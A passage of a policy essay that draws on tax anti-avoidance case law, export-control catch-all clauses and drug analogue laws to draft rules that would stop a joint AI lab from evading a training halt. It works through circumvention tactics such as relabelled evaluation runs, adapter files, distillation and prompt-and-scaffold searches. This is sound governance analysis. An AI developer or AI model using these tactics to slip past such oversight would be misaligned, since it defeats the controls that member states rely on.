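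Where the economic substance doctrine is relevant, section 7701(o) requires that the transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose for entering into it, in each case apart from federal income tax effects. "Transaction" includes a series of transactions, so splitting a scheme into steps does not avoid the test.

A taxpayer who fails the test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return or in an attached statement. Good faith and professional advice are no defence. The higher rate gives taxpayers a reason to disclose doubtful schemes, and a similar rule might give labs a reason to report doubtful runs.

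The Patel case shows that judges look at a transaction's economic effect and its purpose. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two small insurance companies that he controlled. His businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums over four years and deducted the payments. The businesses' commercial insurance covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. Much of the money went through a pooling company and came back. Jones found no meaningful change in the Patels' economic position. When considering purpose, she noted that Patel had asked for the maximum he could pay in, and that his adviser had written the business plan after Patel decided to go ahead.

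### Must a court first find the doctrine relevant?

The statute covers only transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and Congress told courts to decide this as if it had never passed the statute. Jones held that a court must decide relevance separately, before it applies the two-part test, and all 17 other judges who took part agreed. The question was easy in Patel's case because courts had long applied the doctrine to insurance schemes, including a very similar one in 1995. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Tax Court cited the decision when it approved a 40% penalty for another owner of a small insurer.

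The Tenth Circuit took a different approach in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, found a mismatch in the 2017 tax law. American companies could deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries, while a separate tax normally applied to the subsidiaries' earnings. But those earnings escaped the tax if the subsidiary had no actual American shareholder on the last day of its tax year.

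In December 2018 Liberty Global carried out a four-step plan called Project Soy. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of paper earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, on 28 December, an affiliate sold the subsidiary to the British parent. The paper earnings allowed Liberty Global to treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a deductible dividend, and the sale came just in time for the earnings themselves to escape tax.

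The Treasury had issued a regulation to close the gap, but a district court threw it out because the Treasury had skipped the required public comments, so the government relied instead on the economic substance doctrine. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, partly because some steps, such as forming a company, were basic business transactions that judges should leave alone.

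The appeals court rejected this two to one in April. It looked at Project Soy as a whole, because otherwise taxpayers could protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps. It called the dispute over a separate relevance test "a red herring", since the doctrine was relevant anyway when taxpayers tried to use the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress had not intended. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *Relevant?* calls the ruling the first appellate decision on the point.

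Judge Allison Eid, dissenting, would have limited the doctrine to tax provisions whose words depend on economic reality or motive, such as "loss" or "indebtedness", and said the majority gave the government "a blank check". Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) summarises briefs in which outside groups made the same complaint and warned that the tax authority could now challenge routine transactions. In August the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, by nine votes to three according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). Liberty Global normally has until mid-November to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

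The two rulings conflict less in practice than in theory, and both taxpayers lost. Eid cites Patel in support, but Jones did not adopt Eid's narrow limit. Jones looked at whether courts had applied the doctrine to similar transactions and left judges free to identify new ones.

Drafters of a halt can avoid this argument by listing the questions the substance test covers. The test should apply to what counts as training and which stages belong together, but probably not to the compute limit. Otherwise, a lab that used a more efficient method to build a strong model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could not know whether it had obeyed the limit of 10^25. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) makes the related point that Congress's intent in a large, hurried bill can be almost impossible to establish. A halt adopted by nine governments would be no easier to interpret unless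 they stated its purpose.

### Parameters, capability and retention

A substance test for AI could depend on whether the work changed a model's parameters, whether the model became more capable, and whether the lab kept the result, rather than on the project's name.

| Parameters changed? | Capability rose? | Result kept? | Treatment during a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing to keep | Evaluation, allowed |
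| No | Yes, for example through longer computation on each answer | Yes | Not training, so it needs a separate rule |
| Yes | Yes or no | No | Evaluation, if the lab committed itself to deletion beforehand |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed within a small allowance for corrections |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Training, counted in full |

An inspector can easily check for changed parameters by comparing digital fingerprints of the model's files from before and after the work, since any change to a file changes its fingerprint. But engineers can leave the original file alone and store what the model has learned in a small add-on file, called an adapter, so the check has to cover everything the model loads.

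Capability is harder to measure. Someone outside the project should run the same tests before and after, and the lab should not know all the questions, or it could choose tests that miss the improvement. "Kept" also needs a broad meaning, because a lab that deletes a model but saves a million of its answers can train another model on them.

### An evaluation that trains

Suppose during the halt, the joint lab wants to know how dangerous its model would be if thieves stole the weights and trained it to break into computer systems. This is a sensible question, and the lab can't answer it well without doing some of the training itself. It sets up an "evaluation program" in which the model attempts simulated break-ins and reinforcement learning updates its parameters after each batch. The program uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's success rate rises from 22% to 61%, and it also gets better at ordinary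 programming. The lab reports the result to the members and saves the final checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, "for reproducibility".

Under the substance test, the program is training because it changed the model's parameters, raised its capability and kept the result. It is also an evaluation, so the lab has not lied, but all of its computation still counts as training. If the halt allows only 10^23 FLOP of further training per lineage, the lab has used thirty times its allowance.

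If the lab deletes the checkpoint and everything else that would preserve the gain, the members still learn what they wanted to know, and the lab does not end up with a stronger model. Its engineers would remember which rewards worked, but they would have to repeat the computation to benefit. Barnett's doubt about whether states can prove deletion to one another applies here too. If the members need a copy so that others can check the result, an outside custodian could hold it in encrypted form.

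The lab should have to decide before a run starts whether it will delete the model. If it could wait for the results, it would delete the failures and keep the successes. A run should therefore count as training unless the lab has filed a plan to delete the model. If anyone later uses a surviving checkpoint, the whole run should count as training from the day it began.

Patel's conduct suggests that an investigator might also check whether the lab wrote its evaluation plan after the run had started, chose an amount of computation just below a limit, or continued after it had its answer. If the success rate had stopped rising after 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the remaining five-sixths of the computation did little for the evaluation, and an investigator would want to know what it was for.

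### When the safety result and the capability gain are both real

In a tax case, a judge can disregard the tax saving and check whether the transaction had any other effect. In Gregory's case, Averill had none, and Liberty Global admitted much the same about the first three steps of Project Soy. This does not work for a training run, because the more capable model that a halt is meant to prevent is itself a real effect. Almost any successful run would pass a literal copy of the American test. A halt rule therefore has to test for the forbidden effect, even when a legitimate one accompanies it.

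Safety research often produces both safer models and better products. In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method meant partly to make models more honest and less harmful, to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Arguing over whether that was really safety work or product development would be pointless.

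Tax law is fairly tolerant of mixed motives. The purpose apart from tax has to be substantial, but it does not have to be the only one. A lab with a sincere safety team could meet that standard for almost every run, so a halt should not excuse a run merely because it had a substantial safety purpose. (Rules can judge purpose by objective facts instead, but that takes a more carefully drafted definition.)

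Liberty Global is a better model. TaxProf Blog points out that Project Soy included a real transaction, the transfer of the Belgian business to the British parent. The court let that sale stand but disregarded the three artificial steps and denied the deduction they supported. In the evaluation case, the lab can likewise keep its report but lose the checkpoint.

That is impossible when the safety result is in the parameters, as when a lab trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The best available test is then whether the lab could have achieved the same result with less capability. Suppose one version of the training uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP and raises correct refusals from 80% to 97% and the model's programming score from 41 to 42. Another uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP and achieves the same refusal rate, but raises the programming score to 58. The lab should keep the model from the smaller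 run, since the safety result did not require the extra 16 points.

This comparison requires somebody to run the smaller version first, and a difference of a point or two in a test score may be chance. Some safety improvements may also require capability, because a model that knows little chemistry cannot recognise a dangerous request phrased in unfamiliar terms. If no smaller run achieves the result, a classification test cannot determine whether the safety is worth the added capability. The members would have to vote openly on the larger run as an exception to the halt.

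## General anti-avoidance clauses

A substance-over-form test does little to stop a lab from making its model more capable by a method nobody would call training. Tax authorities in several countries use a general anti-avoidance clause to deal with similar problems.

Evelyn Gregory lost because the Supreme Court did not accept that her transactions were a "reorganization". Under a general clause, the government can accept the taxpayer's reading of every word and still deny the benefit because the arrangement defeats the rule's purpose. The American statute, section 7701(o), comes close to this but leaves courts to decide when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. Under a general clause, a judge must identify the rule's purpose even when no word is ambiguous, and most disputes are about where that purpose comes from.

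### Canada's three questions

In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court refused to disregard transactions merely because they had no business purpose. Parliament thought this too lenient and in 1988 added a general anti-avoidance rule, section 245 of the Income Tax Act. The first of its cases to reach the top court was the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), which set out three questions:

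1. Did the transaction, or a series that included it, produce a tax benefit?
2. Was it an avoidance transaction? At the time, this meant one that the taxpayer had not arranged primarily for genuine purposes other than the benefit.
3. Was it abusive, in that it defeated the "object, spirit or purpose" of the provisions the taxpayer relied on?

The taxpayer has to refute the first two points, and the government has to prove the third. If it remains unclear whether there was abuse, the taxpayer wins.

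The scheme in the case resembled Barclays' pipeline deal. Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, bought trailers for $120 million, about $100 million of it borrowed, and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. The intermediary deposited an amount equal to the loan to cover the lease payments, so the lender took little financial risk. For 1997 it deducted $31.2 million for depreciation on the trailers. Both sides accepted that there was a tax benefit and an avoidance transaction. The government argued that the deduction was meant for people who had put money at risk. The Court replied that the Act referred only to "cost", and that Parliament had mentioned economic risk elsewhere when it wanted risk to matter. It also held that judges could not search for an overriding policy of the whole Act and use it against the taxpayer.

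The Supreme Court of Canada applied the clause on the same principles in a companion case, *Mathew v. Canada*, and denied the taxpayers' deductions. The clause therefore had some effect from the start, but only where judges could find a purpose in the particular provisions.

### Deans Knight and the 2024 amendments

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) concerned a struggling drug research company with about $90 million of unused losses and other tax credits, which it could set against any future income. Canadian law generally stops a company from carrying such losses into a new business after someone else acquires control of the company. Control essentially meant a majority of the voting shares.

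In 2008 a venture capital firm, Matco, signed an investment agreement that gave it considerable influence over the company but kept it just short of a majority. Matco then found a fund manager that used the company to raise money from the public and turned it into an investment business. The company claimed nearly $65 million of the old deductions over four years. It had complied with the text, but the Court ruled against it seven to one, because Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control and nothing was left of the old company but its losses.

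York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) concludes that the clause will probably apply whenever a taxpayer achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision aims to prevent. Steve Suarez, a tax lawyer, reads the case more narrowly in *GAAR in 2024 and Beyond*. The government had argued that the limits on losses were meant to apply whenever share ownership changed fundamentally, but the Court stayed closer to the statute's own concept of control, as lower courts did in two later cases. On this reading, a test of functional equivalence helps only if the rule defines clearly enough what it forbids.

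Canada's Parliament strengthened the clause in 2024. The *Income Tax Act* (Government of Canada, 1985) now treats a transaction as an avoidance transaction if the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes", even if another purpose was more important. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse, for example when money moves in a circle and the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss stay the same. The Act also penalizes undisclosed schemes.

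These changes may not matter much. The accounting firm Doane Grant Thornton, in *Significant changes to GAAR* (2024), expects the tax authority to succeed more easily. Suarez thinks the new purpose test will make little practical difference, because cases rarely failed on that question. *IC 88-2 and new GAAR* (Ton-That 2024), a document from the tax authority, reviews the authority's published examples and concludes that all of them come out the same under the new clause. The government also considered giving itself the benefit of the doubt when a provision's purpose was unclear. That might have mattered more, but MacDonald reports that the government dropped the idea.

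### Britain's double reasonableness test

The United Kingdom adopted a narrower clause in the Finance Act 2013. A tax advantage must have been the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. The arrangement is then abusive only if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions concerned.

Because the test uses "reasonable" twice, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether somebody else could reasonably defend it. If so, the taxpayer wins. Under the Act, the judge must consider whether the results fit the policy of the provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority has to prove abuse, and it counts in the taxpayer's favour if the arrangement followed an established practice that the authority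 had accepted.

Before applying the clause, the tax authority must normally refer the arrangement to an advisory panel whose members come from outside the authority. Three members give an opinion on whether the taxpayer's course of action was reasonable. The authority can go ahead even if they side with the taxpayer, but a court must consider their opinion and any official guidance that the panel has approved.

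Double reasonableness protects people who act on a defensible reading of unclear law. It would also protect a joint lab, because engineers disagree about where training ends and ordinary software work begins, and the lab could usually find a respected engineer to defend what it had done. The panel is easier to adopt for AI rules, because its members can understand the subject better than most judges and can give an opinion without a trial.

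### Alta Energy and the known loophole

Canada's clause also covers abuse of tax treaties, and the best-known case in which it failed was a treaty case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg S.A.R.L* (2021). According to the decision, two American firms founded a business in 2011 to develop oil and gas properties through a Canadian subsidiary. In 2012 the owners of the business set up a company in Luxembourg, which bought all of the subsidiary's shares. A year later the Luxembourg company sold them at a gain of more than $380 million. It received none of the money itself and did no other business.

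A 1999 treaty exempted Luxembourg residents from Canadian tax on gains of this kind if the underlying land was used in a business. The company conceded that it had obtained a tax benefit through an avoidance transaction. The government argued that the treaty was meant for residents with real economic ties to Luxembourg, and that a company set up to obtain the exemption had no such ties.

The Court rejected this by six votes to three. Such companies, known as conduits, were well known in 1999. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had written the model treaty that Canada and Luxembourg largely followed. It had been criticising conduits since 1977 and had published several clauses that states could use against them. Canada was putting purpose tests into treaties with Nigeria, Ukraine, Peru and others at about the same time. The Luxembourg treaty excluded certain holding companies,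 and it protected the tax rules on dividends, interest and royalties against conduits, but not those on capital gains. The majority concluded that Canada had knowingly given up the tax to attract investment and now wanted the tax as well.

The dissenting judges thought this approach gave too much weight to what the treaty left out. They argued that Parliament already had a general clause and was entitled to rely on it instead of negotiating a specific rule with every treaty partner. The majority replied that a missing rule does not always prevent the clause from applying, since after any scheme somebody can think of a rule that would have stopped it. It gave weight to the omission here because the states had known about both the practice and the remedy.

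This is a problem for anyone drafting an AI rule in 2026, because the main ways around a compute limit have already been published. Negotiators cannot plausibly claim that distillation or longer computation on each answer took them by surprise. New York's legislature even wrote a distillation rule and then removed it. If New York had a general clause, a developer could use that history to argue that lawmakers had chosen to leave distilled models alone.

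Drafters of a halt agreement should therefore state its purpose in terms specific enough to decide cases. Both sides of almost any dispute could cite "safe AI development" in their favor. Drafters should also state that omitting a known method of circumvention does not permit it.

### The principal purpose test

Many governments had already changed their treaties before the Alta Energy decision. Under an OECD project, they negotiated a multilateral convention, signed from 2017 onwards, that amends existing bilateral tax treaties without separate negotiations. Under the principal purpose test in Article 7, a state refuses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless it is established that granting the benefit would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

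Under Canada's own clause, as vLex's *2023 Federal Budget* points out, the tax authority must still show abuse after it has shown the purpose. Article 7 instead requires the authority only to reach a reasonable conclusion about purpose, and whoever wants the benefit must then justify it.

| | Canada's clause | UK clause | Principal purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose required | The benefit was one of the main purposes | The advantage was the main purpose or one of them | The benefit was one of the principal purposes |
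| What else matters | Whether the arrangement defeats the provisions' purpose | Whether anybody could reasonably defend it | Whether the benefit accords with the treaty's purpose |
| Who has to show it | The government | The tax authority | Whoever claims the benefit |
| Who decides | Courts | Courts, after a panel's opinion | Each state's tax authority and courts |

The majority in Alta Energy thought one of Canada's older purpose tests would most likely have caught the Luxembourg company. Article 7 alone might not have been enough, because under its exception the company could have argued that it had made exactly the kind of investment the exemption was meant to attract, a point the majority accepted. The same convention therefore also adds a statement to the preamble of the treaties it covers, declaring that the states want to avoid taxing income twice without creating opportunities for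 tax avoidance, including by people from third countries who route their investments through one of the two states. This statement makes it much harder to claim that a conduit company serves the treaty's purpose.

Osler's *Supreme Court releases Alta Energy decision* (2021) noted on the day of the ruling that the test's effect on later Canadian cases was not yet clear. The test is still the most relevant of the three designs for a joint lab, because states wrote it for agreements among themselves.

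### What the case counts can show

MacDonald reports that almost 500 Canadian court decisions had considered the general clause by March 2024. The government had won about half of the cases, and more than half of the six that reached the Supreme Court. Vern Krishna's *GAAR and The Westminster Principle* calls the record mixed and attributes the 2024 amendments to frustration with it.

A win rate of one half is poor evidence of how strong the clause is. Taxpayers tend to settle when they expect to lose, and the tax authority tends to drop cases it expects to lose, so judges mostly decide uncertain cases. If the clause became much stricter, both sides would change which cases they settle or drop, and the government might still win about half of the rest.

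Britain's panel provides even fewer cases to count. Its first opinion, in 2017, came four years after the Act and went against a scheme that used gold bullion to reward people working for a company. Most of its later opinions have also gone against the taxpayer. But the tax authority chooses which arrangements to refer and has little reason to pick weak cases, so the panel's opinions are a poor guide to how British companies behave in general.

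Neither count includes schemes that advisers talked clients out of, where a deterrent would have most of its effect. The cases do show that deterrence is incomplete. Canada's clause was twenty years old when Matco made its deal with Deans Knight, and Suarez describes another case in which an investor bought over 99% of the equity of a company whose only asset was its tax losses.

Better evidence would come from comparing what similar companies did before and after a country adopted or strengthened its clause. But governments often change several things at once. Canada strengthened its clause soon after expanding the duty to report certain transactions, so a fall in aggressive planning after 2024 could be due to either change. A study would also need a measure of avoidance, such as tax paid as a share of profits, which also falls when a company uses a relief as the legislature intended.

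### A clause for the joint lab

The joint lab's agreement could contain these two sentences:

> Nobody may use, keep or transfer the result of an activity carried out during a halt if one of the activity's main purposes is to give the lab an AI system materially more capable than the best it had when the halt began, or data or software for building one later. This applies whatever the method, and even if the activity breaks no other rule of this agreement. A halt is meant to prevent such gains, and the parties' failure to name a method they knew of does not show that they meant to allow it.

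The clause's first sentence takes its purpose test from Article 7, and the second deals with Alta Energy. The clause keeps the limit of 10^25 FLOP, and the lab may still train smaller models as long as they don't surpass its best one. If the lab uses an efficient new method to build a better model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it has obeyed the limit but cannot keep the model.

In tax law, a benefit is an amount of money that an accountant can usually calculate. But the Supreme Court of Canada noted in Canada Trustco that a benefit sometimes appears only by comparison with another arrangement. If a company calls a payment an annuity, for example, a judge has to work out what the tax would have been on a wage. A capability gain always needs such a comparison. The clause compares the lab's systems with the best one it had on the day of the vote, because outsiders can test that system and seal a copy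 of it. Comparing them with what the lab would have built without the halt would lead to endless argument. A high starting score would favor the lab, so the testers should use the settings the lab was already using before the vote.

Some benefits are only potential. In 2018 a Canadian appeals court held that a taxpayer who had created a tax attribute, an amount that could reduce tax in a later year, had no benefit until using it. Parliament overruled this in 2022 by extending the definition of a benefit to amounts that could affect tax later. A lab can similarly spend a halt preparing training data and reward models to use as soon as the halt ends, so the clause mentions data and software. Because engineers cannot be ordered to forget what they have learned, the clause does not cover their knowledge.

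Avoiding a deployment rule brings a different benefit. A bloc with 55% of the votes that extends a "research phase" to forty hospitals gets to use a model without the required two-thirds vote, but it gains no capability. A general clause on deployment would therefore need its own statement of purpose.

### A method the text does not name

Suppose the halt has cancelled a reinforcement learning run meant to raise the model's score on a programming test from 40% to 60%. The lab leaves the model's parameters unchanged and sets up an automatic search that writes thousands of versions of the instructions, helper programs and stored notes the model uses. The search tests each version, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. After four months and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model scores 60%.

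None of this is a training run, even in substance, because no parameter has changed.

The first step under the general clause is to establish the gain. The outside testers run the sealed system and the new one on questions the lab has not seen, and find a difference of 20 percentage points. This establishes the gain if the members have defined "materially" as more than five points.

The lab's records show that it gave the search the cancelled run's target, so its purpose is easy to establish. But the clause would apply even without that evidence, because it requires only that the lab wanted a more capable system, not that it wanted to get around the halt. This is deliberately stricter than the tax clauses. MacDonald describes an abandoned Canadian proposal to treat a mere choice as a transaction, and asks whether somebody who has to sell an asset anyway is avoiding tax by selling it in the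 cheapest way. A lab that continued a search it had begun before the vote could make a similar argument in its defence.

The lab's lawyers would then argue from the halt's purpose that the members knew developers can improve a system without changing its parameters, yet chose to limit only training. The same argument won in Alta Energy, and it might well win again if the clause lacked its second sentence. Under that sentence, a gain of 20 points is the kind of gain the halt was meant to prevent, and the lawyers would have to show otherwise.

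The remedy is simpler than for a training run. The lab deletes the new instructions, programs and notes, or hands them to a custodian, and returns to its previous system, keeping the original model.

A British judge applying the double reasonableness test would probably decide the case the other way. Rewriting instructions is ordinary work at any company that uses AI, and a competent engineer could reasonably think that a limit on training allowed it.

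The clause's weak point is its purpose test, which excludes very little because even an engineer fixing a bug wants a more capable system. The clause's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the word "materially". If the margin is too small, routine maintenance becomes risky, but if it is too large, the lab can stay under it by, for example, improving the system by four points and stopping. The lab also can't always predict how much an activity will help. The clause is tolerable only because the lab loses nothing except the result, and a clearer rule would be needed to justify any punishment.

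### Whose reading of the purpose?

States that agree on a statement of purpose can still read it differently, and each tends to prefer the reading that suits it. In the Alta Energy case, Canada relied on OECD commentaries from 2003 and 2017, both written after the treaty, that were stricter about conduit companies. Luxembourg had formally disagreed with the relevant part of the 2003 commentary. The Court refused to use either one because doing so would have changed the bargain without Luxembourg's consent. It was willing in principle to consider later commentaries that only clarified what the parties had already agreed.

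Article 7 doesn't remove this problem, since each state's tax authority applies the test in cases that affect its own revenue. An optional paragraph lets the authority grant some or all of a benefit it has refused. Under the same paragraph, the authority must consult the other state before rejecting a request from one of that state's residents, but the two don't have to agree.

In the joint lab, a member that expects to use the improved programming system would argue that the halt covers dangerous training, not helper programs. A member that fears falling behind would interpret the halt's purpose as covering almost any research. If the members settled such disputes by simple majority, the bloc that can impose a halt could also decide what it covers, and could apply the clause more strictly to its rivals' projects than to its own.

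A better choice would be an independent panel on the British model, whose members no single state can appoint or remove. It should rely on the agreement and on guidance that the member states adopted together, and ignore later statements by individual governments. It would also have to decide faster than the courts did in Matco, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 on a deal from 2008. In a six-month halt, the panel would need to rule within a week or two, and the lab should not use the disputed system while it waits.

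## Catch-all clauses and permitted lists

A general anti-avoidance clause leaves a rule's list of forbidden activities unchanged and takes away what someone gained by getting around it. A catch-all clause adds to the list everything that fits a general description. It can therefore apply to people who weren't trying to avoid the rule, such as an exporter unaware that its product could be useful in a weapon.

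A general description is vaguer than a list, so drafters usually add a trigger that determines when the clause applies. Suppose a company wants to export an industrial pump that is on no control list. Under a knowledge trigger, it needs a license if it knows the pump will go to a missile factory. Under a notice trigger, it needs one only after the government has told it that the pump will go there. Under a capability trigger, it needs one for any pump that reaches a certain pressure, whoever the buyer is.

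The knowledge trigger gives exporters a reason not to ask questions, and the notice trigger has no effect until an official spots the problem. A capability trigger avoids both weaknesses but needs a measurement that manufacturers cannot easily game, which was the difficulty with Nvidia's chips.

### Catch-all clauses in export control

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets up a common system for controlling exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An annex lists the controlled items, and Article 4 is a catch-all for items outside it. An exporter needs a license if its national authority has informed it that an item is or may be intended for any of these uses:

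- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that could carry them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military equipment that somebody exported illegally

An exporter that knows of such a use without having been told must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a license. Member states may also require a license when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, as the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia do (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Regulation has a separate catch-all for items on one member state's national list. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it applies only when the exporter has been notified, and the exporter has no duty to investigate. Exporters must therefore check their customers under a suspicion standard but can leave the checking to the government under a notice standard.

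Part 744 of the US export rules contains similar clauses. Its knowledge triggers are fairly hard to escape by ignoring warning signs, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Several sections also let the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a license for an unlisted item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be put to a forbidden use. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, can take effect immediately, without public comment or any change to the list. Nvidia received one about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, six weeks before the Bureau published its general rule.

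### The H20 letter and what followed

Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the US government told it on 9 April 2025 that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and several other countries. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 performance limits did not restrict either kind of bandwidth. Because the new requirement did, Nvidia could not escape it by renaming the chip or reducing its processing speed a little further.

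Although Nvidia had obeyed the published limits, the letter left it with H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed, for which it reported a $4.5 billion charge in its next quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025).

A letter takes effect quickly once an official decides to send it, but this one came seventeen months after the first H20 samples were due. A letter also binds only the company that receives it. AMD, a rival chipmaker, faced a separate license requirement for its own China chip, the MI308.

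The government soon softened the control, which it had imposed on security grounds. By July it was issuing licenses to approved Chinese buyers, according to Fortune (2025), and in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in return for 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's finance chief said that no regulation set out this requirement. A day later, Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the deal as a model for other companies.

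After the licensing policy changed in January 2026, attention moved to the more powerful H200. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that it had American licenses for small quantities, but that the Chinese government was restricting sales. Sales to China of the H200 and related chips reached $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Because both governments intervened, sales figures are poor evidence of how well the American control worked.

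Chinese companies could also rent computing power from datacenters in other countries instead of buying chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (November 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a datacenter that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Linked datacenters count together. The Bureau can also impose the requirement by notice, so the rule combines all three triggers.

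The rule also addresses suppliers who ask no questions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a datacenter refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. But a catch-all cannot reach beyond the powers of the body that issues it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A joint lab's agreement should therefore say expressly that its technical body may control rented computing as well as the lab's own chips.

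### Altered molecules

If a drug law lists the banned molecules, a chemist can change a few atoms and sell the result until the government adds it to the list. Legislatures have tried three kinds of catch-all clause to prevent this, based on a substance's structure, its effects, or both.

The US Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances meant for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II, the two most restricted classes. The substance must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law then treats it as a Schedule I drug. The Act does not define "substantially similar", and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one substance after expert chemists disagreed. Other courts have generally upheld the Act. However, a conviction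 does not add the substance to a list, so prosecutors have to prove the similarity again in the next case.

Stephen McFadden supplied powders known as bath salts to a video store in Virginia. The packets were labelled "not for human consumption", but in recorded telephone calls he compared the contents to cocaine and crystal meth. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove the necessary knowledge by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know the law. The second option makes the Act easier to enforce than the structuring ban was after *Ratzlaf*. Under a similar standard for a halt, an engineer who knew that a process changed a model's parameters could not defend herself by saying she thought it was legal.

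The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effects alone. It bans the production and supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Because this definition covers coffee and beer, Parliament had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, which makes the Act close to a permitted list. The government's drug advisers had warned in 2015 that psychoactivity is hard to prove beyond doubt, because a laboratory test cannot fully replace observing people who take the substance.

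The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that hundreds of shops had closed or stopped selling the substances. In a household survey, the share of adults under 60 who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% in the year before the Act to 0.4% in the year after it. Among people aged 16 to 24, it fell from 2.6% to 1.2%. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners, whom the survey did not cover. There was no comparison group, so the Act may not have caused all of the decline.

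The third approach classifies substances by chemical structure alone. In 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily put all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made this permanent in July 2025. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, by one or more of five kinds of structural change, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms. A chemist can determine this from a diagram, without testing the substance on animals or people.

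In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office reported that police and customs laboratories encountered these substances about 90% less often in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before. China adopted its own class-wide ban in May 2019, so the effect of the American order is hard to isolate. Deaths involving synthetic opioids kept rising, from about 28,000 in 2017 to 36,000 in 2019, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which was already illegal. Dealers also began to sell nitazenes, opioids with a different structure that the class does not cover.

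| Law | What the test looks at | Main difficulty in court | Main gap or excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Analogue Act | Structure and effect | What "substantially similar" means | Prosecutors have to prove similarity in every case |
| UK Psychoactive Substances Act | Effect | Proving an effect on people | Covers ordinary products unless Parliament exempts them |
| Fentanyl class | Structure | Very little | Misses other structures and includes harmless molecules |

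The burden on research is greatest when a law covers substances that nobody has studied. Work with a Schedule I drug requires a special registration and secure storage, which discourages scientists from finding out whether a molecule is dangerous, harmless or useful. Opponents of the fentanyl ban pointed to federal tests in which at least one member of the class seemed to block opioids rather than act as an opioid. Congress responded by letting scientists already registered for Schedule I or II work start 30 days after giving notice, if certain federal departments fund the project or it is part of an authorised drug trial. In Britain, scientists complained about an early version of the 2016 bill, and Parliament exempted research with ethical approval.

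For AI, a definition based on structure would cover processes that work in a certain way, such as any process that changes a model's parameters. It would be easy to apply but would miss processes that achieve the same result by other means, as structural bans on fentanyl-related drugs missed nitazenes. A definition based on effect would cover any process that makes a system more capable. Drafters would soon need to exempt ordinary, accepted processes, just as effect-based drug bans need an exemption for coffee.

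### The permitted list in MIRI's draft

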